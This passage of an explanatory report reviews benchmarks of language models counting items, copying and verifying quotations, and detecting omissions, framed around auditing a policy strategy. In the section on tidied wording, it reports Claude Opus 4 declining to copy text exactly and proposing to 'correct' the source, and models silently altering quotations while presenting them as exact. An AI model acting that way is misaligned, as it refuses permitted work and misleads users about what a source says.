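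A model with a high counting capacity can still miscount. When Dai and Fan mixed the target item with other items and asked their six open-weight models for an immediate answer, accuracy fell to between 10% and 48%, at counts the same models handled easily in a plain row. Having to pick out the right items adds a source of error. Reasoning can help with this, as Shan and colleagues found, but a model may still miss a mention.

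Parts of a policy document can come close to a row of identical items. Suppose the strategy has an action plan with 150 rows and a status column, and the extraction software reads the table column by column. The model then receives "On track, On track, Delayed, On track" without the name of the action beside each status. Asking how many actions are on track then tests the model's counting capacity. Keeping each status next to its action would make the items easier to tell apart.

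### Classifying passages and totalling them

Bertsch and colleagues published OOLONG, their test of category counts, in November 2025. For the synthetic half, they took ten collections of short texts that already carried labels, such as news topics or positive and negative reviews. They removed the few items that two modest models both labelled wrongly, then joined the rest into documents of 1,000 to 4 million tokens. Each item had a date and a user number, but the model had to work out its label. The mix of labels varied at random, so a model couldn't do well by assuming, say, that half of all reviews are positive.

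Some questions ask about the whole document, such as which label is most common or how many items have a given label. Others ask about particular users or changes over time, which were hardest for the models. Answers that are a label, date or comparison have to match exactly. Numerical answers earn partial credit of 0.75 to the power of the error, so an answer off by two scores 0.56 and one off by ten scores 0.06. The rule ignores the size of the total, so reporting 98 when the truth is 100 scores the same as reporting 1 when the truth is 3.

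The models of 2025 did well on short documents and badly on long ones:

| Model (2025) | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86 | 76 | 46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74 | 56 | 48 |
| o3 | 87 | 63 | 37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88 | 57 | 25 |

Gemini's score fell partly because, on long documents, it often hit its output limit while still reasoning and returned nothing, which scored zero. DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model, scored below random guessing for a similar reason. In 60% of a sample of its reasoning texts, it never gave an answer, apparently because it tried to label every item and ran out of space.

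To see which step went wrong, Bertsch and colleagues wrote the correct label beside each item, so that GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5-nano only had to find the relevant items and add them up. Scores rose by only 1 to 11 points, and the gain was no larger on long documents. Mislabelling therefore explains little of the drop in scores on long documents. Most of the difficulty is in keeping track of many small results, which a model would also have to do to tell an advocacy group how many passages deal with access to food.

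2026 models reading the whole text without tools score higher at this length but are still far from perfect. Pham and colleagues gave GPT-5.6-sol 50 OOLONG questions on documents of 128,000 tokens, and it scored 64%. In *Trained Agentic Context Management* (October 2026), Sandlund tested GPT-5.4 on new questions generated in the same way. Its score fell from 72% at 10,000 tokens to 60% at 40,000, 56% at 160,000 and 48% at 320,000, while random guessing would score 16% to 23%.

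These results don't combine into a neat record of progress. Sandlund used only 30 questions per length, so a difference of several points may be chance, and the mix of questions differed from that in the original test. GPT-5.4's 72% at 10,000 tokens is even lower than GPT-5's 86% at 8,000. Averages over several lengths can mislead too. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026) cites a score of 59% for GPT-5 with the full document, but that figure covers documents from 1,000 to 4 million tokens. For a 300-page strategy of about 192,000 tokens, the scores at 128,000 and 160,000 are the relevant ones, and they run from 56% to 64%. (Several 2026 systems do better by writing code or dividing the document among copies of a model.)

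The other half of OOLONG uses real speech. Its documents are transcripts of *Critical Role*, a show in which actors play Dungeons & Dragons, and fans have recorded every dice roll and spell. One question, for example, is how many rolls an episode contained. The best 2025 model on this half, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 60 on one episode (about 55,000 tokens) and 48 on three. The players may discuss one spell for many turns or return to it an hour later, so a reader has to decide whether two mentions refer to one event. The same problem arises when the strategy repeats a commitment. If a promise appears in the foreword, chapter 4 and the summary, the question has to make clear whether the group wants it counted once or three times.

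### What changes a count: length and number of mentions

Longer documents usually contain more of the items being counted, so most tests change the length and the number of items together. Sandlund's results help separate the two effects because GPT-5.4 took both OOLONG and RULER, a 2024 set of 13 tasks that mostly ask the model to find one or a few planted facts. GPT-5.4 averaged 93% to 95% on RULER at every length from 10,000 to 320,000 tokens, so length alone did little harm when it needed only a few facts. Over the same range, its score fell by a third on OOLONG, where it had to use nearly every passage.

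Dai and Fan's results are consistent with this. Across their 11 formats, the number of tokens per item explained about 1% of the variation in a given model's capacity. The number of items still limited how well models counted, even when splitting items into more tokens made the row longer.

A high average on RULER can hide poor counting. One of RULER's 13 tasks gives the model a long list of words and asks for the ten most common. A model that scored 0% on this task and 100% on the other twelve would still average 92%, so GPT-5.4's average of 93% to 95% is weak evidence that it can tally words. Sandlund also trained a small model that splits a document among copies of itself. At 320,000 tokens, it averaged 86% on RULER but scored 18% on the common-word task.

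Kim, Russell and colleagues (2025), in *One ruler to measure them all*, tested the common-word task more closely. Their benchmark, ONERULER, runs in 26 languages at lengths from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. In the easy version, each of the ten most common words appears 30 times and every other word appears 3 times. The models, all from 2025 or earlier, averaged 36% in English. In the hard version, the common words appear 20 times and the others 10 times, and no model got above 1%. Much of the reason seems to be that the counts are closer together. (OpenAI's o3-mini, set to high reasoning effort, used up its 10,000 output tokens on almost every list in both versions without answering.)

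These figures are old, and newer models probably do better, but the pattern is still a reason to be cautious about comparisons. If the strategy uses "food security" 104 times and "resilience" 98 times, a model may well reverse the order, although it would easily notice that "food security" is more frequent than "allotment".

### Language

ONERULER also tested whether models could find planted facts in books, and their accuracy depended on the language. The accuracy gap between the five languages with the largest Wikipedias and the five with the smallest grew from 11% at 8,000 tokens to 34% at 128,000. On texts of 64,000 and 128,000 tokens, Polish came first with 88%, English sixth with 84%, and Chinese fourth from the bottom with 62%.

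The ranking of individual languages is somewhat uncertain. Kim and colleagues used a different book for each language, so the four-point difference between Polish and English could partly reflect the books. The gap between large and small languages is better supported, since it covers ten languages and widens as the text gets longer. Results from English tests may therefore not carry over when an organisation audits a strategy in Swahili or Tamil.

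Language also affects how much text fits in a model's context window. The same Tamil document came to 42,124 tokens in Google's Gemini and 103,990 in Alibaba's Qwen, because each company splits text into tokens differently. A document that fits in one model's window may therefore be too long for another's.

The language of the instructions also affected accuracy. With English texts of 64,000 tokens, average accuracy was 91% with English instructions and 71% with Korean ones. With Korean texts of 128,000 tokens, switching the instructions from Korean to English raised accuracy from 61% to 78%. Groups working on a document in a less widely used language could also ask their question in English and compare the two answers.

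### The wording of the question

In *Sequential Enumeration in Large Language Models*, Hou, Zorzi and Testolin (2025) asked five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, how many items were in lists of 10 to 100 letters or words. Whether the models counted at all depended on which of four kinds of instruction they received. The first told the model to count openly, using numbers or other marks to keep track. The second did not say how to count, the third allowed counting only "in your mind", and the fourth forbade counting.

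None of the models counted systematically unless instructed to. Open counting gave the highest accuracy, and the other instructions generally produced estimates. The GPT and Gemini models' estimates were fairly close to the correct numbers, which makes them easy to mistake for counts. Errors grew with list length under every instruction.

The researchers also reversed the task and asked the models to write a given number of items. With open counting, even the open-weight models did this well, but they did much worse at counting a list they had not written. A model can number each item as it writes a list, but when it reads one, it has to match its numbers to existing text without losing its place. Writing a correctly numbered list is therefore no evidence that a model can count the items in a document.

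In Hou and colleagues' tests, mixed lists were slightly easier to count than lists that repeated one item. Dai and Fan's models did worse on mixed sequences, but their task was different. They had to count one kind of item and skip the others, as a model must when counting a term in a policy document. In Hou and colleagues' mixed lists, every item counted towards the total, and the differences between items made them easier to tell apart.

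Dai and Fan found no prompt that raised capacity above that of their bare question, but they tried few alternatives, mainly reasoning and long neutral text before the question. They didn't test a range of counting instructions, so the right wording might still help with short lists. Their result does suggest that changing the wording won't let a model count far past its limit on identical items.

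Adding other work to the prompt may make the count worse. When Claude Sonnet 5 also had to follow a chain of linked words, its capacity fell to 67% of normal. A rule about coloured grids seemed to lower Gemini 3.7 Flash's capacity to 81%, but a harmless text of the same length lowered it to 91%, and the difference between the two results could be chance. Other extra tasks had no clear effect. The evidence is thin, but asking for one count per prompt takes almost no extra effort.

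Prompt wording matters most when the answer could be zero. In ONERULER, Kim and colleagues hid a sentence in a book that gave a "magic number" for some word, then asked the model for the number. When the prompt also told the model to answer "none" if no such number existed, average accuracy at 128,000 tokens fell by 32%, even though the number was always there. In many of the errors, especially o3-mini's, the model wrongly answered "none". The researchers suspect that the extra instruction made models too cautious, or that the models had trained on versions of the task where an answer always exists.

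Leaving out the "none" option would not solve the problem, since users sometimes need to know that a term is missing. In tests where the book contained four numbers belonging to other words but no right answer, models often returned one of those four numbers. An advocacy group that asks "how often does the strategy mention allotments, if at all?" could get a false zero, or a count of passages about the allotment of funds.

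## Controlled tests of copying and checking quotations

Suppose the advocacy group wants to quote the food strategy on school meals. If the group asks a chatbot what the strategy says without uploading it, the model has to recall the words from its training text. If the group uploads the strategy and asks for the key sentence, the model has to copy it. If the group asks whether the strategy contains a sentence from its draft, the model has to check one text against another. A model may be good at copying and poor at checking, or the reverse, though people tend to treat all of this as one skill.

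### Recalling words from memory

A model can't recall a document that was not in its training text. If the ministry published the strategy after the developer finished collecting that text, any "quotation" the model gives without opening the file is a guess at what such a strategy would say. (A chatbot with web search may find the real document, but then it is copying.)

Models also invent references to texts that have been public for decades. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) asked eight successive default models of free ChatGPT to draft legal documents from the same 92 prompts. They checked the 8,000 or more case citations against CourtListener, a free database of US court opinions, and Westlaw, a commercial one. They counted a citation as invented if no such case existed or if the reference led to a case with a different name. The invented share was about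 25% for the GPT-3.5 models, 1.23% for an early GPT-4o model from mid-2024 and 6.57% for GPT-5.1, from late 2025. Newer models included more citations in each document.

Recalling a quoted sentence exactly is presumably harder than recalling a citation, which is only a name and a few numbers, but the study did not test quotations from memory. In a related test it includes, older models had to state what a court had decided, given only the citation and the year. Liu and colleagues checked 300 of these answers and found 42 correct, although in choosing them they had favoured answers that an earlier study had labelled as sound.

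### Copying from a supplied document

Chen and Ou (2026), in *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion*, measured verbatim copying while testing a tool for schools in Taiwan. The tool reads an interview between a teacher and a parent and drafts an Individualized Education Program, the plan a school writes for a child with special needs. It must quote the parent for each concern it records. Chen and Ou removed spaces and line breaks and converted variant characters to one standard form, then checked whether each quotation appeared as a continuous string in the interview.

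This test used ten short interviews of roughly 1,800 characters each. GPT-5.4 had written them, and two special-education teachers had rated them as realistic.

| Model | Quotations found word for word | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38 of 40 | 95% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 34 of 36 | 94% |
| Breeze-7B, after extra training | 17 of 21 | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15 of 32 | 47% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 13 of 32 | 41% |
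| Breeze-7B, before extra training | 7 of 28 | 25% |

The instructions asked for concerns drawn from the parent's own words but did not say that the quotations had to match exactly, so the low rates partly reflect how GPT-5.4 and Gemini interpreted the request. Some failures were due to punctuation. When Chen and Ou also ignored punctuation, both models' rates rose to 59% (19 of 32). The other 13 quotations from each model still differed in some way, but Chen and Ou did not sort these differences by kind.

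The sample is small, so by the usual formula for a proportion, 15 out of 32 is compatible with a true rate from 31% to 64%, and 38 out of 40 with 83% to 99%. Errors may also cluster within interviews, which would widen both ranges. The gap between the two pairs of commercial-scale models is too large to be due to chance, but the sample is too small to rank the models within each pair.

Of the four large models, GPT-5.4 scored closest in meaning to the teachers' own plans, but it quoted word for word only half as often as DeepSeek and Llama. A good paraphrase scores well on meaning but fails a test for exact wording, so a group can't judge a model's quotations by how well it summarises.

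Breeze-7B, a small model for Traditional Chinese, improved from 25% to 81% after training on 582 examples that followed the teachers' practice of quoting exactly. On 55 further interviews it copied 87% to 89% of its quotations correctly. The training taught a convention as much as a skill, which suggests that stating the convention in the request would help the other models, though Chen and Ou did not test this. However the request is worded, searching the document for each quotation takes seconds and shows definitively whether it appears there.

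### Copying when the text is long

Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested a much simpler kind of copying on much longer texts. Chroma, which makes search software for AI applications, gave models one word repeated between 25 and 10,000 times, with a single different word somewhere in the row, such as "apples" among copies of "apple". The models had to reproduce the text exactly. The test used seven pairs of words, with 1,090 versions of each, and the score was based on how many single-character edits separated the output from the original. Reasoning was off or at its minimum.

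Every model did worse as the text grew. Some kept repeating the word until they ran out of output tokens, and others stopped too early. Models were more likely to put the one different word in the right place if it was near the beginning. Gemini models wrote words that were not in the input, typically starting at 500 to 750 words. A few models sometimes refused the task, including GPT-4.1 in 2.55% of attempts and Claude Opus 4 in 2.89%, and Chroma excluded these refusals from the scores.

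The models are all from mid-2025 or earlier, and a row of identical words is an unusual thing to copy, as are the rows of letters that Dai and Fan's models could copy only up to a few hundred letters long. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well models copy a sentence from chapter 4, in which each word differs from the last.

A test called MRCR, short for multi-round co-reference resolution, is closer to ordinary quoting. The model receives a long artificial conversation in which a user has asked for similar pieces of writing several times. It then has to reproduce one of them, for example the second poem about tapirs, to take the illustration in LLM Stats' *OpenAI-MRCR*. To succeed, the model must find the right passage among lookalikes and copy it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, gives scores for a hard version with eight similar passages:

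| Model | 256,000 to 512,000 tokens | 512,000 to 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 91.5% | 73.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0% | 96.3% |

In 2025, GPT-4.1 scored 46.3% on a version of the test with only two similar passages in texts of up to a million tokens, according to LLM Stats. The strategy, at about 192,000 tokens, is shorter than any text in the table, so its length should no longer stop the best models from reproducing a given passage.

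These are the best scores at any reasoning setting, and a chatbot may run at a lower setting or receive only part of the file. MRCR also specifies the passage by its topic and its place in the order. The group would more likely ask for "the sentence where the government commits to school meals", and the model would have to decide which sentence that is. A score below 100% doesn't show whether the model picked the wrong passage or changed some of the words.

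MRCR requires models to reproduce text, and the interview study did not. This may be why the newest model does so well on MRCR while GPT-5.4 altered half of its quotations from two-page interviews. The comparison supports this explanation but does not settle it, because the models and texts differ.

### Finding every quoted statement

Auditors often want all the statements that a document attributes to someone, such as everything that farmers' unions said in a consultation. Vincent, Shi and Fang (2026), in *LLM Performance Benchmark for Journalistic Source Annotations*, tested language models on this task using 43 news stories. Trained students at Santa Clara University marked 645 statements that reporters had taken from a source. Of these, 280 contained a direct quotation and 365 were paraphrases or other attributions. Two students independently marked the same 100 statements, and their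 agreement on the statements themselves scored 0.95, where 1 is perfect.

Thirteen models, all from 2025 or earlier, then received the students' instructions and annotated every story at least three times, with reasoning off in the standard setup. They found 62% to 84% of the statements.

| Model | Statements found | Name of the source correct |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 80% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 80% | 83% |
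| GPT-4.1 | 78% | 87% |
| GPT-5 | 74% | 85% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62% | 88% |

The models rarely missed a sentence with quotation marks and "said" or "according to", but they had trouble with attributions that look less like quotations. Three models missed "Several of them said they were confused by the arrests". In the same story, a university regent "stressed she was speaking as an individual". GPT-4.1 returned a different sentence about her, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 returned nothing. A list made this way would lean towards people whom reporters quote formally. Vincent and colleagues worry about this because communities with less standing often appear in less formal attributions.

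The best model still left out about one statement in six. *Detecting Journalistic Sourcing at Scale* (Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, 2026), a short summary of the study, gives 80% as the minimum for a first practical use, but an audit meant to list every statement needs far more.

The 84% is the share of statements found, which may be higher than the share copied verbatim. When the researchers compared the two students, they counted two statements as the same if their similarity in meaning scored at least 0.8. If they scored the models the same way, as seems likely, a lightly reworded statement would count as found.

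### Checking whether a quotation is in the source

Liu and colleagues also built the most direct test of checking, LePhantomCite, which has 1,300 excerpts. Of these, 1,000 come from 245 briefs (written arguments) that lawyers filed in US federal appeal courts between 2012 and 2021, before AI drafting was common. The researchers planted errors in half of these 1,000. The other 300 excerpts are the model-written statements of court decisions described earlier, 258 of which are wrong.

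There are five kinds of error: 158 nonexistent cases, 189 case names that belong to another reference, 177 wrong page numbers, 167 misquotations and 416 claims that the cited case does not support. A language model made the misquotations by replacing one or two words of a real quotation with synonyms. For example, a dispute that "falls within those carve-outs" became one that "resides within those exclusions". The meaning stays the same, so the error can be found only by comparing the words with the original.

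The researchers ran five models as agents, choosing a series of actions and seeing the result of each. Each model could look up a citation on CourtListener, open the court's opinion, search within it or search the web, for up to 30 steps per excerpt. After every step, it updated a written record of which citations and quotations it had confirmed. The same models also did the task without search, judging from memory. For comparison, the researchers also tested Claude Code, Anthropic's agent software, running the 2026 model Claude Opus 4.8 with similar search tools.

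All of them had to return the faulty passages, and a returned passage counted as correct if it contained the planted error or was part of it. The results below come from 390 excerpts set aside for testing.

| System | F1 without search | Precision with search | Recall with search | F1 with search | Misquotations found with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.8 | not tested | 76.1% | 62.8% | 68.8% | 71.7% |
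| GPT-5 | 45.2% | 40.8% | 84.4% | 55.0% | 95.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 37.4% | 28.9% | 65.0% | 40.0% | 64.3% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 20.0% | 21.1% | 55.1% | 30.5% | 42.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.0% | 16.9% | 66.9% | 27.0% | 78.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.7% | 12.0% | 41.1% | 18.6% | 31.0% |

The paper's figures for GPT-5 replace those in an earlier blog post by the same researchers, which included 82.8% recall overall and 82.6% on misquotations.

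### What an F1 score of 55% means

The F1 score combines precision P and recall R in a single number that is high only if both are high:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

A reader who knows F1 and recall can therefore work out the precision. For GPT-5 with search,

$$P = \frac{F_1 R}{2R - F_1} = \frac{0.55 \times 0.844}{1.688 - 0.55} \approx 0.41$$

For every 100 real errors, GPT-5 found 84 and raised about 122 false alarms, so about six in ten of its flags were wrong. Claude Code found 63 and raised about 20 false alarms. Neither is reliable enough to be the only check, but GPT-5 suits someone who has time to look at every flag and needs to miss as few errors as possible, while Claude Code suits someone who will stop reading the flags if most of them are wrong.

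The recall figures for the five kinds of error are consistent with a total of 314 errors in the 390 test excerpts, of which GPT-5 found 265. Its precision implies that it flagged about 650 passages, about 385 of them wrongly. That is roughly one false alarm per excerpt, and an excerpt typically contains two citations.

Precision would be even lower in a carefully edited draft, where errors are rarer. With a tenth as many errors and the same number of false alarms, about one in 16 of GPT-5's flags would be correct, and about one in four of Claude Code's. These are rough estimates from the published percentages, and precision in a real draft could be higher or lower.

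Search raised recall for all five models, but it lowered the F1 scores of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-8B because their false alarms grew faster than their correct flags. One cause was that models sometimes treated a case missing from the database as if it were not real. The test excerpts cite 132 genuine cases that a CourtListener lookup does not return. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 87 of them as faulty, GPT-5 flagged 33 and Claude Code flagged 14. After a failed lookup, GPT-5 often searched for another court document that cited the same case.

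### How well agents catch misquotations

GPT-5 scored 95.2% on misquotations, much better than its overall score suggests. It spent 37% of its actions searching within opinions it had already opened, more than any other model the researchers tested in the same software. Searching within an opinion is the step that catches a changed word. Qwen3-8B spent 15% of its actions that way and found 31% of the misquotations. However, the test portion held only a few dozen misquotations, and the researchers put the margin of error on GPT-5's score at about six points.

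This test does not show how often an agent flags a correct quotation, because the models did not label their flags by kind of error. The 41% precision covers all five kinds together. Finding 95% of misquotations therefore does not mean that most flags on quotations are right.

In 8.2% of excerpts, GPT-5 found a quotation in the opinion and then searched for it again with slightly different wording. When the second search returned nothing, it sometimes treated the quotation it had already confirmed as uncertain. GPT-5 also ran out of steps in 29.5% of excerpts, which accounted for over a third of the errors it missed, among the error types the researchers reviewed.

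The group's task is easier in that the agent has the full text of a single source and doesn't need to search a database. But it may also be harder, because the longest brief the researchers collected has more than 1,000 citations, and they expect agents to be less reliable on such documents than on short excerpts.

The planted misquotations are also milder than the ones that would embarrass the group, such as "will fund" in place of "may fund", where one word changes the meaning. A model that relies on meaning might detect this change more easily than a synonym, but LePhantomCite has no separate score for it.

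### Tidied wording

When a model copies a quotation, it can correct the grammar, drop a hesitation or replace an odd word with the expected one without marking the change. The altered text still looks exact because it is in quotation marks.

In the clearest documented case, the model deviated from its instructions openly. Chroma's test asked Claude Opus 4 to reproduce exactly a row of "apple" containing one "apples". The model noticed the odd word and offered, among other options, to correct it to match the pattern. In other replies it described the word as an error in the source and would not copy the text.

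Many of the altered quotations in the parent interviews were probably tidied up without any indication of the change. The teachers judged the transcripts partly on whether they had the fillers and self-corrections of real speech, which writers usually clean up when they quote someone. But Chen and Ou published no breakdown of the failures, so this is an inference, and some of the 26 failures that punctuation does not explain may be looser paraphrases.

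People also misquote sources. While reviewing GPT-5's apparent false alarms, Liu and colleagues found 17 real mistakes that lawyers had made in the original briefs, years before language models were in use. One brief quoted a court as writing "jurisdiction over all" instead of "jurisdiction of all", and another had "vesting authority" instead of "vesting of authority". A group should therefore run its string search on quotations typed by its own staff as well as those supplied by a model.

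The researchers also found ambiguous cases, such as "fact checking" for "factchecking". They accepted a flag on these but did not penalise a model for passing them. An audit's normalisation rules need to settle such cases in advance.

### Merged passages

A merged quotation joins words from two places in the source as if they were one sentence. A reader who looks up the first few words will find them and may stop there. A string search for the whole quotation finds no match. The same is true of the group's fourth quotation, which leaves out words without marking the gap.

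None of these tests counts merged passages separately, so it is unknown how often models merge them. The reason to expect merging is that models confuse similar passages in tests such as MRCR and the hidden-code tests in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, although those tests don't show that models merge the passages. The strategy would be a good document to check for merging, because it repeats some of its commitments in slightly different words.

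A string search also fails to match a fair quotation that contains an ellipsis. The group can search for the words on each side of the ellipsis separately and check that both pieces are on the same page in the right order. Someone then has to read the omitted text.

### The right words with the wrong speaker or page

A quotation can match the source exactly but be credited to the wrong speaker, as the fifth quotation in the group would be, or to the wrong page. A string search won't show who is speaking.

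Wrong page numbers were the hardest errors to detect in LePhantomCite. GPT-5 found 52.8% of them and Claude Code 3.6%. Liu and colleagues attribute this mainly to access. Free databases often lack the official page numbers, and about a fifth of the opinions the agents retrieved had no usable text or no pagination. The result is therefore poor evidence of how well models check page numbers in a PDF that has one on every page. The group needs to decide whether it cites the printed page number or the PDF's own count, which may differ by the length of the front matter.

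The best evidence on whether models notice a statement credited to the wrong speaker comes from tests on court decisions. In *When Citations Mislead?*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) wrote 3,396 short statements about decisions of New York's highest court and gave seven models the full text of the decision each time. The models had to say whether the decision supported the statement, contradicted it or did neither. One set of false statements credited the majority's ruling to a dissenting judge, or a dissenting judge's view to the majority. The models classified 86% of these correctly on average, and two models scored only 77%. The average was 97% for false statements that changed a condition in the ruling, such as "admissible if" to "admissible regardless of".

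Demir and Canbaz excluded quotations from their examples, so applying their results on paraphrased statements to quotations is an inference. It is a reasonable one because the difficulty comes from the document's structure. A changed condition contradicts a sentence on the page, while the judge's name may appear only at the start of an opinion, many pages earlier. A sentence in the middle of the strategy's long summary of consultation responses presents the same problem.

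In the Santa Clara study, models correctly named 80% to 90% of sources. These scores probably cover only the statements a model found, because a missed statement has no name attached and most models scored higher on names than on statements. If so, the name was wrong, missing or incomplete for 10% to 20% of the statements found.

### Approving a near-match

The most worrying fault in a checker is to confirm a quotation that is almost right. In LePhantomCite this happened whenever a system passed a synonym swap, which Claude Code did for 28% of the misquotations and the weakest agent for 69%. (Some of these are cases that the agent never got around to checking, so they are approvals only in the sense that no flag appeared.)

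Demir and Canbaz found a similar weakness when the models had the full source. Overall, the seven models judged 4.3% of the statements that a decision contradicted to be supported, and 15.4% of those that a decision neither supported nor contradicted. The latter rate ranged from 3.7% for Gemini 3 Flash Preview to 48.8% for Llama 3.3 70B, an older open-weight model.

To see why, they read the 27 statements that at least six of the seven models had got wrong. Some contained very small changes. In others, the models seemed to rely on legal knowledge from outside the document. One statement described a case as being about leaving the scene of a personal injury accident. The decision cited only the number of a traffic law. The description is a fair account of the law, but it isn't in the document, and most of the models marked it as supported.

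Models may approve misquotations for the same reason, giving the wording less weight when the meaning is right. This explanation fits the results, but neither study tested it. Errors of this kind differ between models, and at least one of the seven was right on all but 8 of the 3,396 statements. Demir and Canbaz suggest having several models vote, but did not try this.

The group can check quotations more simply by asking the model for the closest sentence in the strategy and its page number. Searching the strategy for that sentence shows whether the model copied it correctly, and the group can then compare it with the draft word by word. If the group only asks "Is this quotation in the strategy?", a yes gives it nothing to verify. Some systems can output only text that is in the source, which removes the copying step.

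## Controlled tests of detecting omissions

A checker can search a document for the words of a quotation, but an omission leaves no words to search for, so the difficulty of detecting it depends on what the checker can compare the document with. The advocacy group might have both the ministry's draft of the food strategy and the final version, and want to know which paragraphs the ministry cut. It might have the strategy and a four-page summary for its members, and want to know what the summary leaves out. Or it might have only a list in the strategy, such as the groups of people at risk of hunger, and want to know who is missing. Researchers have run tests that resemble each of these cases.

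### An original and a cut copy

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models an original text and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, and asked for the missing lines. The 4,302 cases were poems, number sequences, and code changes from GitHub. In one sequence, the original ran 117, 121, 125, 129 and the copy ran 117, 125, 129. The prompts averaged only 5,000 tokens, including both versions.

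A model could list every missing line by repeating the whole original, so Fu and colleagues scored replies by F1, which also penalises listing lines that were not removed. If a tenth of the lines were removed, repeating everything would give a recall of 100% and a precision of 10%, for an F1 of about 18%.

| Model (2025 or earlier) | Average | Code changes | Poems | Number sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
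| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 71.2 | 30.9 | 87.3 | 95.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 69.6 | 40.0 | 72.7 | 96.0 |
| o3-mini | 60.7 | 38.9 | 65.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3 | 36.2 | 54.3 | 57.5 |
| GPT-4o | 42.0 | 39.4 | 38.4 | 48.1 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 14.7 | 17.3 | 4.9 | 21.9 |

No model scored above 40 on code changes. Mixtral's average was lower than the score a model would get by repeating the whole text. Reasoning raised Gemini's average by 7.6 points and Claude's by 2.7, but it used about 8,000 extra tokens per case, more than the whole prompt.

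Fu and colleagues attribute the low scores to how attention works, since a missing line has no tokens for the model to attend to. To test this, they put a marker reading "missing line" at every gap in the copy. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score without reasoning rose from 66.9 to 83.3, and its score on code changes rose from 35.7 to 64.9. The gains fit the explanation, but a marker also shows where to look, which would help a human proofreader too. Claude still missed many lines of code with every gap marked, so attention to gaps can't be the whole problem.

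In a second comparison, three of the models had to find Harry Potter sentences that the researchers had inserted into poems and code. They scored about 99 on poems and at least 86 on code. Added text is clearly easier to find than omitted text, though a Harry Potter sentence also stands out in code for reasons unrelated to attention.

Models also scored lower when fewer lines were missing, which matters because auditors often look for two or three cuts in a long document. The scoring probably accounts for part of this, because repeating the whole text earns 18% when a tenth of the lines are missing and 67% when half are. Claude scored 78.8 on poems when the instructions came before the two texts and 66.1 when they came after, so the group should put its question first.

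Newer scores are scarce. In June 2026 the website for *AbsenceBench: Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing* still listed the original 14 models, with a top average of 71.2. *Croissant Tasks* (Benjelloun, Bianco and colleagues, 2026) reports a re-run of the test on Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model. It scored about 99 on poems and 100 on number sequences, but only 23 or 45 on code changes, depending on the prompt. The re-run was meant to show whether an AI agent could rebuild a published test from a structured description, so it may differ from the original in ways that affect the score. Still, the results suggest that models improved quickly on poems and numbers and much less on code. Neither source covers a model released in 2026.

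The group doesn't need a model for this task. Fu and colleagues point out that a simple program can solve every case, and a word processor's document comparison does much the same job. Two versions of a 300-page strategy would also come to about 384,000 tokens, far longer than anything in the test. A model is more useful afterwards, for sorting the deleted paragraphs by subject.

### A source and its summary

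A summary rewords its source and deliberately leaves most of it out, so a line-by-line comparison doesn't help. The checker has to decide which facts mattered and whether the summary conveys them. Much of the evidence comes from medicine, where AI scribes draft notes from conversations between doctors and patients.

Fox and colleagues tested eight designs of AI judge on such notes in August 2026. The designs came from three choices:

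- whether the judge checked the note for accuracy alone or for completeness too
- whether it answered yes or no or gave a score out of ten
- whether it answered once or eight times

Across the eight designs, scores on pairs of notes ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content and from 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions, as given earlier. The simplest judge scored 0.50 on omissions, which is chance. The judge that checked completeness, gave a score and answered eight times did best on omissions, with 0.63. When the researchers repeated two of the designs with a Gemini model, they got 0.95 and 0.96 for added or altered content and 0.55 and 0.68 for omissions, so the weakness isn't limited to one company's models.

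Pair scores are also a best case, because they compare a flawed note with a complete version that nobody has in practice. On single notes, the simplest judge flagged 9.6% of the notes with an omission and 8.9% of the complete ones. Telling it to check completeness raised these rates to 40.3% and 31.8%, so it was mostly flagging more notes of both kinds.

Fox and colleagues also tried repeated voting, different answer formats and software that rewrites prompts automatically. None produced a usable checker at their settings, which allowed no reasoning. The most helpful wording change was an explicit instruction to report omissions. It doubled detection from 13% to 26% with no increase in false alarms, but the judge was already flagging 12% of complete notes.

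### Listing the facts first, then checking each one

Fox and colleagues got better results by replacing the open question "Is anything missing?" with many small questions about specific facts. Their pipeline has four steps:

1. A model reads only the transcript of the consultation and lists the important facts, about 39 on average. It doesn't see the note, so the note can't influence the list.
2. A second pass removes facts that are duplicated or unsupported and grades the rest by importance.
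3. A model checks each remaining fact against the note and marks it as fully present, partly present or absent.
4. The software flags the note if any fact graded critical is absent.

This pipeline flagged 24.6% of the notes with an omission and 2.7% of the complete ones. Suppose a clinic has 300 notes, 100 of which have an omission. The pipeline would flag about 25 of those 100 and about 5 of the 200 complete notes. About 25 of its 30 flags would be correct, so a flag is worth acting on. The lack of a flag is only weak evidence that a note is complete, because about 75 of the 270 unflagged notes (28%) would still have an omission, compared with 33% of all 300 notes.

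Fox and colleagues also tested a cheaper version in which the model, with reasoning on, lists the facts and checks them all in a single reply. The table shows results for both versions and two of the eight earlier designs on the same 300 notes.

| Checker | Flawed notes flagged (of 100) | Complete notes flagged (of 200) | Share of flags that are right | Share of unflagged notes with an omission |
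|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no, accuracy and completeness, asked eight times | 42 | 64 | 40% | 30% |
| Score out of ten, accuracy and completeness, asked eight times | 8 | 13 | 39% | 33% |
| List, then check each fact (pipeline) | 25 | 5 | 82% | 28% |
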